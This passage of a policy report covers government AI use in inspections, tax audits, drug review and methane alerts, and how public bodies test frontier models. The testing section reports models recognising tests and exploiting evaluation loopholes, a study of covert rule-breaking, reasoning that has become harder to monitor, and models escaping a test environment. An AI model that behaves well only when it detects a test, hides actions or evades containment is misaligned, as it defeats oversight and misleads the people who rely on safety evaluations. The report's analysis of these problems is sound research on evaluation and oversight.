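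1. The team collects 15 years of records on each facility, including its location, its industry and how well it has obeyed other laws. This produces tens of thousands of variables.
2. For each past inspection, the team gives the model what the agency knew beforehand and whether inspectors then found a severe violation. The model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the site broke a rule in the last five years or shipped more than five tons of waste.
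3. The team tests the model on a year it has not seen. It trained on records from 2000 to 2013, predicted which sites would have violations in 2014, and then compared its predictions with what inspectors found.
4. The model scores every site. If 400 of 1,000 trees classify a site as a violator, it scores 0.4. Inspectors start with the highest scores.
5. The inspectors' findings go into the records, and the team trains the model again.

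Agencies can neglect to use the results of their inspections to improve their AI models. In May 2025, the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration recommended that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) use audit results to monitor and refine its models (*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, 2025). According to Accounting Today, the IRS agreed to do so as far as staffing and new Treasury guidance would allow.

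A model that learns only from the violations inspectors found has a blind spot where they haven't looked. Retraining doesn't fix this and can make it worse. If inspectors have always visited chemical plants and never dry cleaners, the model ranks dry cleaners as low risk. Inspectors then visit chemical plants again the next year, and the new data make dry cleaners look even safer by comparison.

### Gains on paper and gains in the field

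This selection problem makes tests on past data hard to trust. The hazardous-waste model's records covered only about 2 per cent of sites, according to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*. On those records, the model seemed likely to raise the share of inspections that find a severe violation by 46 per cent.

The EPA's regulators were unconvinced, so the researchers proposed testing the model's choice of sites against the agency's. In preliminary results, inspectors found severe violations at 22 per cent of the sites the EPA chose and 40 per cent of those the model chose. The final improvement was 79 per cent, or 82 per cent according to the UChicago Energy & Environment Lab, which ran the project. The EPA then decided to use the model nationwide.

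Models rarely do better in the field than on paper. One likely reason this one did is that the paper test could only use sites that inspectors had already visited, so it left out good targets that the EPA had overlooked. Greenstone calculated that, at the preliminary rates, the roughly 1,190 inspections of the 2017 financial year would have found 214 additional severe violators.

The other well-known results are simulations. In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) predicted which facilities would fail a water-pollution inspection. Sending inspectors to the riskiest ones could detect more than seven times as many violations as current practice. When they gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection and accounted for differences in states' inspection budgets, the simulation detected only twice as many. An agency planning its own system should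 expect something closer to this smaller gain.

Workplace safety has better evidence on whether inspections work. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allocated some of its inspections at random, so researchers could compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not inspected. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 inspections prevent 2,400 serious injuries. The same number might have prevented up to 4,800 if OSHA had used machine learning to choose the workplaces.

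Johnson and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where to send inspectors. One prioritised places where a visit would prevent the most injuries, and the other prioritised places where the most injuries would occur without a visit. The second did nearly as well, which is useful because an agency can count injuries but can't observe which ones a visit prevented.

| Inspections | Gain predicted from past data | Gain measured in the field |
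|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste (EPA) | 46% higher hit rate | 79% higher |
| Water pollution (Hino and colleagues) | Over 7 times the violations, or double with practical limits | Simulation only |
| Workplace safety (Johnson and colleagues) | Up to twice the injuries prevented | Simulation only |
| Air pollution (EPA) | Almost double the detection rate | Trial proposed in 2026 |

The air-pollution trial would test whether inspectors use the predictions, since an experienced inspector who distrusts the ranking may ignore it. According to J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It*, the researchers want to give inspectors access to the model in stages, track the results in official records and satellite data, and ask inspectors how their beliefs change.

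A high hit rate is also less impressive when most sites are breaking some rule. Between 2020 and 2024, American inspectors visited 5,499 of the 6,827 largest producers of hazardous waste and found violations at 4,661 of them, or 85 per cent, according to SEJ's *Watchdog*. Inspectors can easily find violations at such sites without AI, so a model is useful there only if it can pick out the severe ones. The inspectors also missed their quota by about a fifth. Better targeting could ensure that they skip the less dangerous sites, but it would not give them time to visit them all.

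### Why some inspections should stay random

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 inspections a year and 5 per cent of sites are in breach. If it chooses sites at random, it finds about 50 violations. If it follows a model that is right a quarter of the time, it finds 250. If it follows the model for 900 visits and chooses the other 100 at random, it finds:

900 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.05 = 230

With the random visits, the agency catches 20 fewer violations, or 8 per cent of the total, but the visits show what the model misses. If 1 per cent of sites have a kind of violation that is absent from the model's training data and that it never ranks highly, a hundred random visits have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one such site (1 − 0.99^100). After three years, the chance is 95 per cent.

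A hundred visits are too few to measure the overall violation rate accurately. If the true rate is 5 per cent, inspectors will usually find between one and ten violations, so a jump from three to seven may be due to chance. The agency should combine several years of results before deciding that companies are behaving worse.

Random visits also deter companies from gaming the model, but perhaps only weakly. If the agency oversees 10,000 sites, 100 random visits a year give each site a 1 per cent chance of being visited. A manager who has worked out how to get a low risk score and saves £20,000 a year by breaking the rules would have to fear a penalty of more than £2 million to be deterred. Where fines are small, the agency needs more random visits or evidence of violations that the company cannot hide.

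The Environment Agency is moving away from inspections at fixed intervals and wants to spend less time on sites with consistently good records. That makes sense for most of the waste sector, where 91 per cent of permits were in the top two compliance bands in 2024. But some sites may have good records because inspectors missed something, and the agency would have little chance of finding out without occasional unexpected visits.

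### What tax audits reveal about the choice of target

A model that predicts well can still send auditors to the wrong people if its designers choose the wrong thing for it to predict. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for the tax year 2014. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers, although the IRS doesn't use race to select audits. The IRS doesn't record race either, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods.

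Much of the gap came from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The main IRS programme for auditing them targeted overclaimed credits rather than unpaid tax in general. Suppose one taxpayer wrongly claims a child and receives $3,000, while another hides business income to avoid $8,000 of tax and collect $2,000 in credits they aren't owed. A model designed to find only overclaimed credits would pick the first taxpayer, although the second cost the government more than three times as much.

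Black claimants were more likely to have broken the rules on claiming children, but the claimants who underreported the most, often by hiding business income, were disproportionately not Black. When Elzayn and colleagues simulated the same number of audits using a model that looked for all underreported tax, it chose fewer Black taxpayers and detected more unpaid tax. Each audit would cost more, however, because checking a business's accounts takes longer than checking whether a child qualifies. The prediction model also seemed to contribute to the gap, perhaps because the available data predicted errors better for some groups than for others.

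The researchers could test other targets only because the IRS had audited nearly 72,000 taxpayers at random. Ordinary audits provide no information about the people the IRS did not choose. About 2 per cent of audits for 2014 were random, compared with 10 per cent in the example above. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used random audits to show that higher earners were more likely to misreport their tax, even though IRS audits spiked among the lowest earners.

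The problem also arises outside tax. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues found in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* that design choices in models of water pollution could create or reduce disparities between groups.

These tax data are more than ten years old, and outsiders can't easily check whether the IRS has improved. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, but 65 did not appear in public reports because they were too sensitive or still research. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that the IRS has also paid the data company Palantir $1.8 million to test three AI models for choosing cases, and that it is unclear whether the work will continue. Some secrecy is justified, because tax cheats who knew the selection rules could use them to avoid an audit.

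### The FDA's assistant, Elsa

Drug regulators have to read enormous applications, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given all its staff a language model called Elsa to help. FDA officials said in 2026 that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for a review, according to the law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. If Elsa halved that work, it would free about a quarter of a reviewer's time.

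The early version, launched in June 2025, was unreliable. Gizmodo reports that three employees told CNN it invented studies or misrepresented real ones, while others found it helpful for meeting notes and summaries. One employee said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*.

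Even a low error rate leaves a lot of checking. If a summary cites 40 studies and each citation has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 55 per cent. The reviewer doesn't know which citations are wrong, so they have to check all 40. At five minutes each, that takes more than three hours. The summary is still worth using if it saved two days of reading, but not if it saved an afternoon.

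In May 2026 the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 data sources (FDA, 2026). Elsa can therefore search the agency's own files, which should make invented studies less common. The FDA says its experts verify the results, but the announcement gives no error rate. Progress may also slow because several senior people have left and nobody knows how quickly their successors will pursue the AI strategy (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

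Elsa's mistakes so far have been in reading documents, where a reviewer can look up a study and find that it doesn't exist. The FDA also uses AI to plan inspections. Errors there are harder to notice, because inspectors won't see a violation at a factory the agency decided not to visit.

### Methane alerts that nobody answers

Detection is most clearly ahead of enforcement in methane monitoring. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which uses data from more than 30 satellite instruments to find large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, mostly from oil and gas sites. AI models separate probable leaks from background noise, and analysts check each one before they alert the government and the company. With AI, the analysts can process 12 to 15 times as much data, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026).

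UNEP (2026) reports that by June 2026 the system had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries, and only 13 per cent of alerts were getting a response. The rate in 2025 was about 12 per cent. A response means only that someone investigated and sent information back, so some answered alerts may concern leaks that are still open. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reports that by November UNEP had confirmed action on 46 leaks in 13 countries. That is fewer than one leak for every 100 alerts, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because one leak can set off many alerts. Some of the repairs were also very valuable. One in Algeria stopped a decades-old leak that was warming the climate as much in the near term as half a million cars.

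UNEP gave no new worldwide response rate in November, but it said that 13 countries now answered at least 80 per cent of their alerts and that nine of them answered every one. These countries get the same kind of alert as everyone else, which suggests that the main obstacle is what governments do with it. UNEP can't order anyone to repair a pipe. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* therefore urges governments to give a named office the staff and legal power to make companies respond. For the most urgent leaks, the International Energy Agency (IEA) suggests this timetable:

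| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Assign an official and classify the alert | 1 day |
| Notify the company | 1 day |
| Company finds the source and repairs it, or makes a plan | 10 days |
| Official verifies the response | 10 days |
| Record the event and report back to UNEP | 8 days |

Almost all of the 30 days come after the company has heard about the leak, so finding it a day sooner would help only a little.

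Detecting more leaks could make a country's response rate look worse. If a country answers 130 of 1,000 alerts and better AI then doubles the number of alerts, the rate falls from 13 to 6.5 per cent even though the country still answers 130. The better AI could still be useful if officials used the extra information to respond to the biggest leaks.

Follow-up can be a problem for national regulators too. In May 2026 the watchdog that oversees the Environment Agency found weaknesses in how the agency planned waste inspections, identified the causes of violations and followed up. AI that ranks sites could help with planning. The agency is introducing an ordinary case-tracking system for follow-up, which may be at least as useful as the AI.

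### When companies use AI too

There is less evidence on how companies will use the same tools, but some of their incentives are clear. A company could swamp a regulator with compliance documents, and lobbyists could swamp it with public comments on a proposed rule. If an agency that usually gets 2,000 comments got 200,000, each worded differently, software that removes identical letters would no longer help, but a language model could group the comments into perhaps 300 distinct arguments.

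American agencies have to respond to the significant points in comments, not count votes, so a flood of comments shouldn't decide the outcome by itself. The more serious danger is that staff miss a letter from a plant worker who knows something new. An agency could reduce this risk by having people read a random sample of the comments the model grouped together, much as it would keep some inspections random.

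AI could also help companies evade regulators. Where inspection records are public, a company could use them to train an imitation of the regulator's model, then test changes to its paperwork until its predicted risk fell. Hino and colleagues warn that agencies need to guard against such manipulation. Keeping the model secret helps only partly, because a company can build a good imitation from the records alone. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest companies and researchers to find the model's mistakes.

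Diligence can be hard to tell from evasion. Skadden advises drug companies to run their applications through AI before filing them. A company that does this may find and correct a real error, which saves everyone time. It may also learn which awkward result the FDA's model is likely to flag and describe it in more reassuring terms.

Regulators are harder to fool when they use data that the company doesn't control. For example, a factory that falsifies its emissions report can't alter satellite images. Regulators can also compare records from two parties. In October 2026, England began requiring digital tracking at sites that receive waste, and the system should eventually follow waste from where it is produced to where it ends up. If a builder reports sending 20 tonnes to a landfill that records only 12, the builder would need help from someone at the landfill to hide the discrepancy.

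Companies' own AI could also make honest compliance easier to check. Mapistry, which sells environmental software, says its AI can read the scanned forms that accompany hazardous waste and save customers hours of work. This is the company's own claim, but current models can easily do the task. If companies produced such records in a standard format, a regulator with 10,000 sites and 500 inspections a year could check every site's paperwork monthly and reserve its inspections for sites with discrepancies.

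Companies that use the same software can all make the same mistake. If 3,000 companies use a program that misclassifies a solvent, their records will all contain the same error, and a model that looks for unusual companies won't flag it. An inspector who opens a drum at any one of them could discover the error, and the software company could then correct it for all 3,000.

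## Can governments use AI to supervise the companies that build it?

A government that wants to test an unreleased AI model usually needs the company that built it to provide access. Britain and the United States rely on companies to grant it voluntarily, while the European Union has legal powers over models on its market. AI lets testers run and review far more tests than they could by hand, but the newest models are harder to test, and a regulator that uses a company's own model to judge the company may share its blind spots.

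### What the public bodies can demand

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful models before companies release them. It is the best-funded body of its kind, with about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The institute has no regulatory powers, but companies use its results. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

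The same documents list none found by the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the center's, probably because it also counts a loan to the center worth $5 million a year. AISI has more than three times as many staff.

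CAISI has good access to models for such a small body. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it can test what a model could do for someone who got past them. But nothing obliges a company to sign such an agreement or act on the findings.

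The center has had little influence on the government's decisions either. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took the model offline in June, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president. The White House removed the center's new director four days after he started in April, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments.

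In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, the center's officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Some people told the Associated Press that this could bring the center more prominence and money. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Because the findings are secret, outsiders can't tell which side is right.

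The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three with legal powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so a dangerous one could be in use for weeks before officials finish investigating it.

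### How a model evaluation works

Suppose a public body wants to know whether an agent that books hospital appointments will open patient records it has no permission to see. It might proceed as follows:

1. **Define failure.** The testers decide what counts, for example whether opening a record by mistake and closing it at once is a failure.
2. **Build the tests.** They create a simulated hospital system with invented patients. People might write 20 situations, and a language model could turn them into 1,000 variations.
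3. **Run the agent.** Software starts many copies of the agent at once and records everything each one does. This record is called a transcript.
4. **Grade the results.** A simple program can check whether the agent opened a forbidden file. A second AI model, called a grader, can judge less clear-cut behaviour, such as whether the agent misled a receptionist.
5. **Read the transcripts.** AI looks for problems that nobody thought to define as failures, and people examine what it finds.
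6. **Interpret the findings.** People decide whether the failures are serious and whether the simulation was realistic enough to matter.

AI saves most of the labour in steps 2 to 5. The extra tests this allows are valuable because serious failures may be rare. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 sessions, 100 tests have only a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, while 3,000 tests have a 95 per cent chance.

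Transcripts matter because an agent can reach the right result in a bad way. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking might miss a huge mistake along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on tasks this simple.

Reading everything by hand soon becomes impractical. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 transcripts would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Suppose the agent misbehaved in 100 of them. A grader that catches 80 per cent of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would flag 278, which people could read in 93 hours. They would confirm 80 cases and could then estimate how many there were in total:

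estimated cases = confirmed cases ÷ share the grader catches = 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100

The estimate is only as accurate as the 80 per cent figure, so testers have to measure how well the grader works before they trust it.

### Why the newest models are harder to test

Testers are running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. METR, an American non-profit that estimates the length of the tasks models can complete, says its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model can do nearly everything in a test, the result gives only a lower limit on its ability.

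AISI's hacking tests have the same problem, and six long tasks are too few to measure a model's ability precisely. Mythos Preview solved all six, but a model that could solve only 61 per cent of tasks this hard would have a 5 per cent chance of doing the same.

Using AI to write longer tests helps only partly, because someone still has to confirm that each task is possible and find out how long it takes a person. Having three experts each try a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work for one test. AISI worked on its Zero Energy range for five months, which is about how long it takes for the length of hacking tasks that models can handle to double.

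Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to recognise tests and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study in which they trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. For one model, o3, the share of tests with covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the researchers also found that the models often recognised they were being tested, and that this made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

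The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. If it always behaves well when it does:

observed failure rate = real failure rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

An agent that misbehaves in 2 per cent of real sessions, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in them, would appear to misbehave in only 0.2 per cent of sessions. Running ten times as many tests would make testers more confident in this figure without correcting it.

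Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can read it for signs that the model has recognised a test, such as a remark that the situation looks like one. This method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra has become harder to monitor. If a model's reasoning no longer shows that it has noticed a test, testers would have trouble telling whether a good result means that the model is safe or that it recognised the test.

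Records of real use would avoid much of the problem, since there is no test for the model to recognise. A regulator could examine a random sample of sessions from the first month after release, with names and private details removed. But the company holds those records, and any harm may have happened by then.

### Judging a company with its own model

Suppose the grader in the hospital example comes from the company under test. It still catches 80 per cent of bad transcripts from other companies' agents, but only 40 per cent of those from its own company's agent, because the two models had similar training and make similar mistakes. The testers confirm 40 bad transcripts, divide by 0.8 to account for the ones the grader missed, and report 50. The real number is 100, so even though nobody has cheated, the company's agent looks twice as safe as it is.

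The problem is worse if the company used the same grader in training, because the agent will have learned to produce behaviour that the grader approves of, whether or not the behaviour is good.

A regulator can also come to depend on the companies for its tools. In October 2026 the British government promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic committed another £200 million in credits for their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The credits may well help the laboratory find outbreaks. The laboratory will not supervise those companies, but if AISI found a serious fault in one of the donors' models, ministers would have to consider the effect on their own laboratory. The country's AI minister said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious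 plan for AI* (2026) that Britain cannot afford to "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

Private companies also supply tests. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Scale made it through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A small agency can't employ specialists in every science, so it is reasonable to use outside tests. But the agency also needs to know who has seen the questions, because a model trained on them may score well without being any safer.

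### Making the checks more independent

Using graders from several suppliers is probably the easiest improvement. If three graders each catch 60 per cent of bad transcripts and make independent mistakes, together they will catch 94 per cent (1 − 0.4^3). If each also wrongly flags 2 per cent of good transcripts, people would have to read about 670 of the 10,000, taking roughly 220 hours. As with BioWatch's two rounds of tests, the benefit shrinks if the graders make the same mistakes, which is likely if they were trained on similar data.

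Testers can check a grader by giving it transcripts that people have already read. The company's own grader would catch about 40 of 100 known bad transcripts from the hospital agent instead of 80, which would expose the problem at once. This check takes little more than a week of reading. It works only for kinds of misbehaviour that people already recognise, so testers should also read a random sample of transcripts that no grader flagged.

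A public body could also build its own grader from an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, so the supplier couldn't change the model without the testers knowing. But the grader would be less capable than the newest models, and might not understand what a model better at hacking or programming was doing in a long transcript. A sensible compromise is to let a rival company's frontier model do most of the reading and use the in-house grader to check it.

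Deeper access would help testers tell when a model has noticed that it is being tested. They may find signs of this in its internal calculations even when its written reasoning doesn't mention a test. This research is still immature, and companies have good reasons to protect their models from theft. The EU can demand such access in some circumstances, but AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for it.

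All of this requires experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that these experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 33 and leave almost nothing for computing.

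### Who chooses the auditor and who can stop a release

The Trump administration has mostly asked companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 the president signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no common method of testing.

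At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

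The bigger weakness is that each company chooses its own auditor. An auditor who recommends delaying an important model may lose the client. A good auditor may still be honest, and an AI company has an interest in learning that its model is dangerous before its customers do. But the incentive not to recommend a delay is strongest when the delay would be expensive, which is also when the public most needs a frank answer.

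Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies would see more, and could notice a problem during training, months before a model is ready for release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that AI companies let such evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators would still work on the company's terms. According to the Associated Press, the companies can limit independent evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

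The US government is also setting up a system for companies to report incidents. Its Super Intelligence Force, the task force in charge of AI policy, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The reporting system should give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late reports, but their first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that they may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards.

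Britain's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents and deal with AI agents that act against their instructions, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The government is also examining stronger legal protections.

Some American lawmakers want a licensed profession of AI auditors. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the testing center license private organisations to audit models. Each frontier company would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. California's legislature has considered related ideas since 2025. The original version of one bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private certifiers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Another, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Licensing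 can exclude incompetent auditors, but auditors still have a conflict of interest if the companies they audit choose and pay them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government | Taxpayers | The company |
| CAISSI | US government | Taxpayers | The company, unless another part of the government intervenes |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Taxpayers | The company before release; the Commission can order a withdrawal afterwards |
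| White House accord | The company | The company | The company |

The American government has shown that it can intervene. It used export controls against Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But the testing center had at most a marginal role in either decision, so a company can't know in advance which test results would lead to a ban, and the public can't check whether a ban was justified.

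In American car safety, by contrast, the government crash-tests cars itself, publishes the results and sets national standards. It could move towards a similar system for AI by choosing the auditors and paying them from a levy on the companies. A levy of $100 million a year, split equally among the accord's six signatories, would cost each about $17 million, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions it takes to develop a leading model.

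Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks the center will need close to that $100 million a year. The bill he is sponsoring would provide $20 million and give the center a permanent basis in law. The bill would not let the center delay a release, but it calls for a study of whether the center should have more authority.

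## Does defensive AI start an arms race?

If one country buys AI to protect its networks, a rival may see a threat and buy more of its own. The rival has to guess what the new AI is for, because governments don't get access to one another's systems, whereas an agency testing a company's model usually gets some. Both countries can end up less safe even though neither wanted to attack.

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe and provoke a response. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If attacking is easier, a frightened state has a reason to strike early. Even a peaceful state can't protect itself without alarming its neighbours when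 its defensive measures look the same as offensive ones.

| | Others can tell defence from attack | Others can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Defending is easier | Very stable | Some mutual fear, but states can be safe without arming heavily |
| Attacking is easier | Aggression is possible, but preparations give warning | Most dangerous |

### Which tools look threatening

Sewage monitoring is one of the least threatening defences, because a laboratory that finds polio in sewage gains no ability to spread it, and neighbouring countries benefit from the warning. Other countries can still be suspicious of who runs the laboratory. Berke writes in *Defense-Forward Biosecurity* that the US Defense Department has run a disease surveillance programme since 1997, with at least nine laboratories abroad. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons at laboratories in Ukraine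 that the department had funded under a different programme. The UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no such weapons work. The accusation would have been harder to make if a civilian health agency had paid for the laboratories.

A model that ranks factories for inspection doesn't threaten other states either. Supervising AI companies is more difficult, because ministers may hesitate to delay a powerful model if they think a rival country won't delay its own.

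Tools that find software flaws are at the other extreme. CISA got Mythos in June 2026 to look for flaws in government code, around the time Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use it in offensive operations. Both agencies need the model to find flaws, and the main difference is whether someone then writes a patch or an exploit. Chinese officials who know only that the US government has Mythos can't tell whether it will be used for defence or attack.

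Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) argues that even breaking into another country's network can be defensive. In one example, the NSA hacked a group of Chinese hackers and learned about their targets and tools, which helped it protect American networks. States also break in before a crisis because an intrusion can take months to prepare. Officials who discover the intruder can't tell whether it is looking for signs of a coming attack or preparing to cut off the electricity, since the same access allows both. They may assume the worst and break into the other side's networks in return.

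AI could ease or worsen this problem. If an AI agent can get through a network in hours, a state has less need to keep a secret foothold there for years. But the victim also has less time to work out what the intruder wants.

Some intrusions are accidents. In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped what the company believed was an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the models' safeguards and failed to contain them, and reject the popular idea that the models had "gone rogue". If the models had reached a Chinese ministry instead, its officials would have seen a powerful American AI attacking them and would have had no quick way to check that it was a mistake.

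Offensive realists doubt that a state can reassure others by choosing defensive measures. They expect aggressors to hide their intentions, so they see a peaceful posture as weak evidence of peaceful intentions (Blagden, 2021, *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*). But some postures are hard to fake. For example, a state that publishes the security flaws it finds largely gives up the chance to exploit them.

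### Who gains when both sides have better tools

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend £3 million to overcome defences worth £1 million, the ratio is three and the defender has the advantage. This definition is harder to apply to computer networks, where there is no territory to take. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the balance can mean so many things, from the likelihood of an attack to the damage it does, that asking which side it favours is probably not very useful. Policy should still try to shift the balance towards defence.

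A government still needs to know whether it will be safer if everyone's tools improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) using contest success functions, which give each side's chance of winning based on what both sides invest. In simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, they found that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. For example, extra soldiers help an invader exploit gaps in a thinly guarded border until the defender has enough soldiers to cover all of it.

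An example with software shows how this works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find the same share of them, *p*. The defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed:

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

If the attacker and defender each find 10 per cent of 100 flaws, the attacker finds ten, of which the defender has on average repaired one, leaving nine. If each finds 50 per cent, 25 are left. At 90 per cent nine are left, and at 99 per cent about one. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after that. A race to build better scanners could eventually make everyone safer, but it might make things more dangerous first. Governments will find it hard to tell how far along they are, because nobody knows how many flaws remain to be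 found.

Even in the last stage, defenders are at risk, because an attacker may need only one flaw. When both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one that works. At 99.9 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

The example also assumes equal skill. If the attacker finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the defender 50, the attacker has 45 usable flaws. If their skills are reversed, the attacker has five. A software company with access to its own source code may well find more flaws than its attackers, but a town council probably won't. The council gets some protection from its suppliers' work, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that organisations often have enough custom software and equipment to need their own investment in security.

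The assumption that defenders repair flaws immediately matters most. Suppose they repair only a share *r* of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them. The formula becomes 100 × p × (1 − r × p), with these results:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | If it repairs half | If it repairs a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
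| 50% | 25 | 38 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 70 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 74 |

If defenders fix no more than half of the flaws they find in time, better tools on both sides will never start to help them. That could well happen. About five months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed at most about a quarter of the flaws reported to them by May. Attackers might never have found some of those flaws, but the result suggests that governments should worry more about fixing flaws than about finding them.

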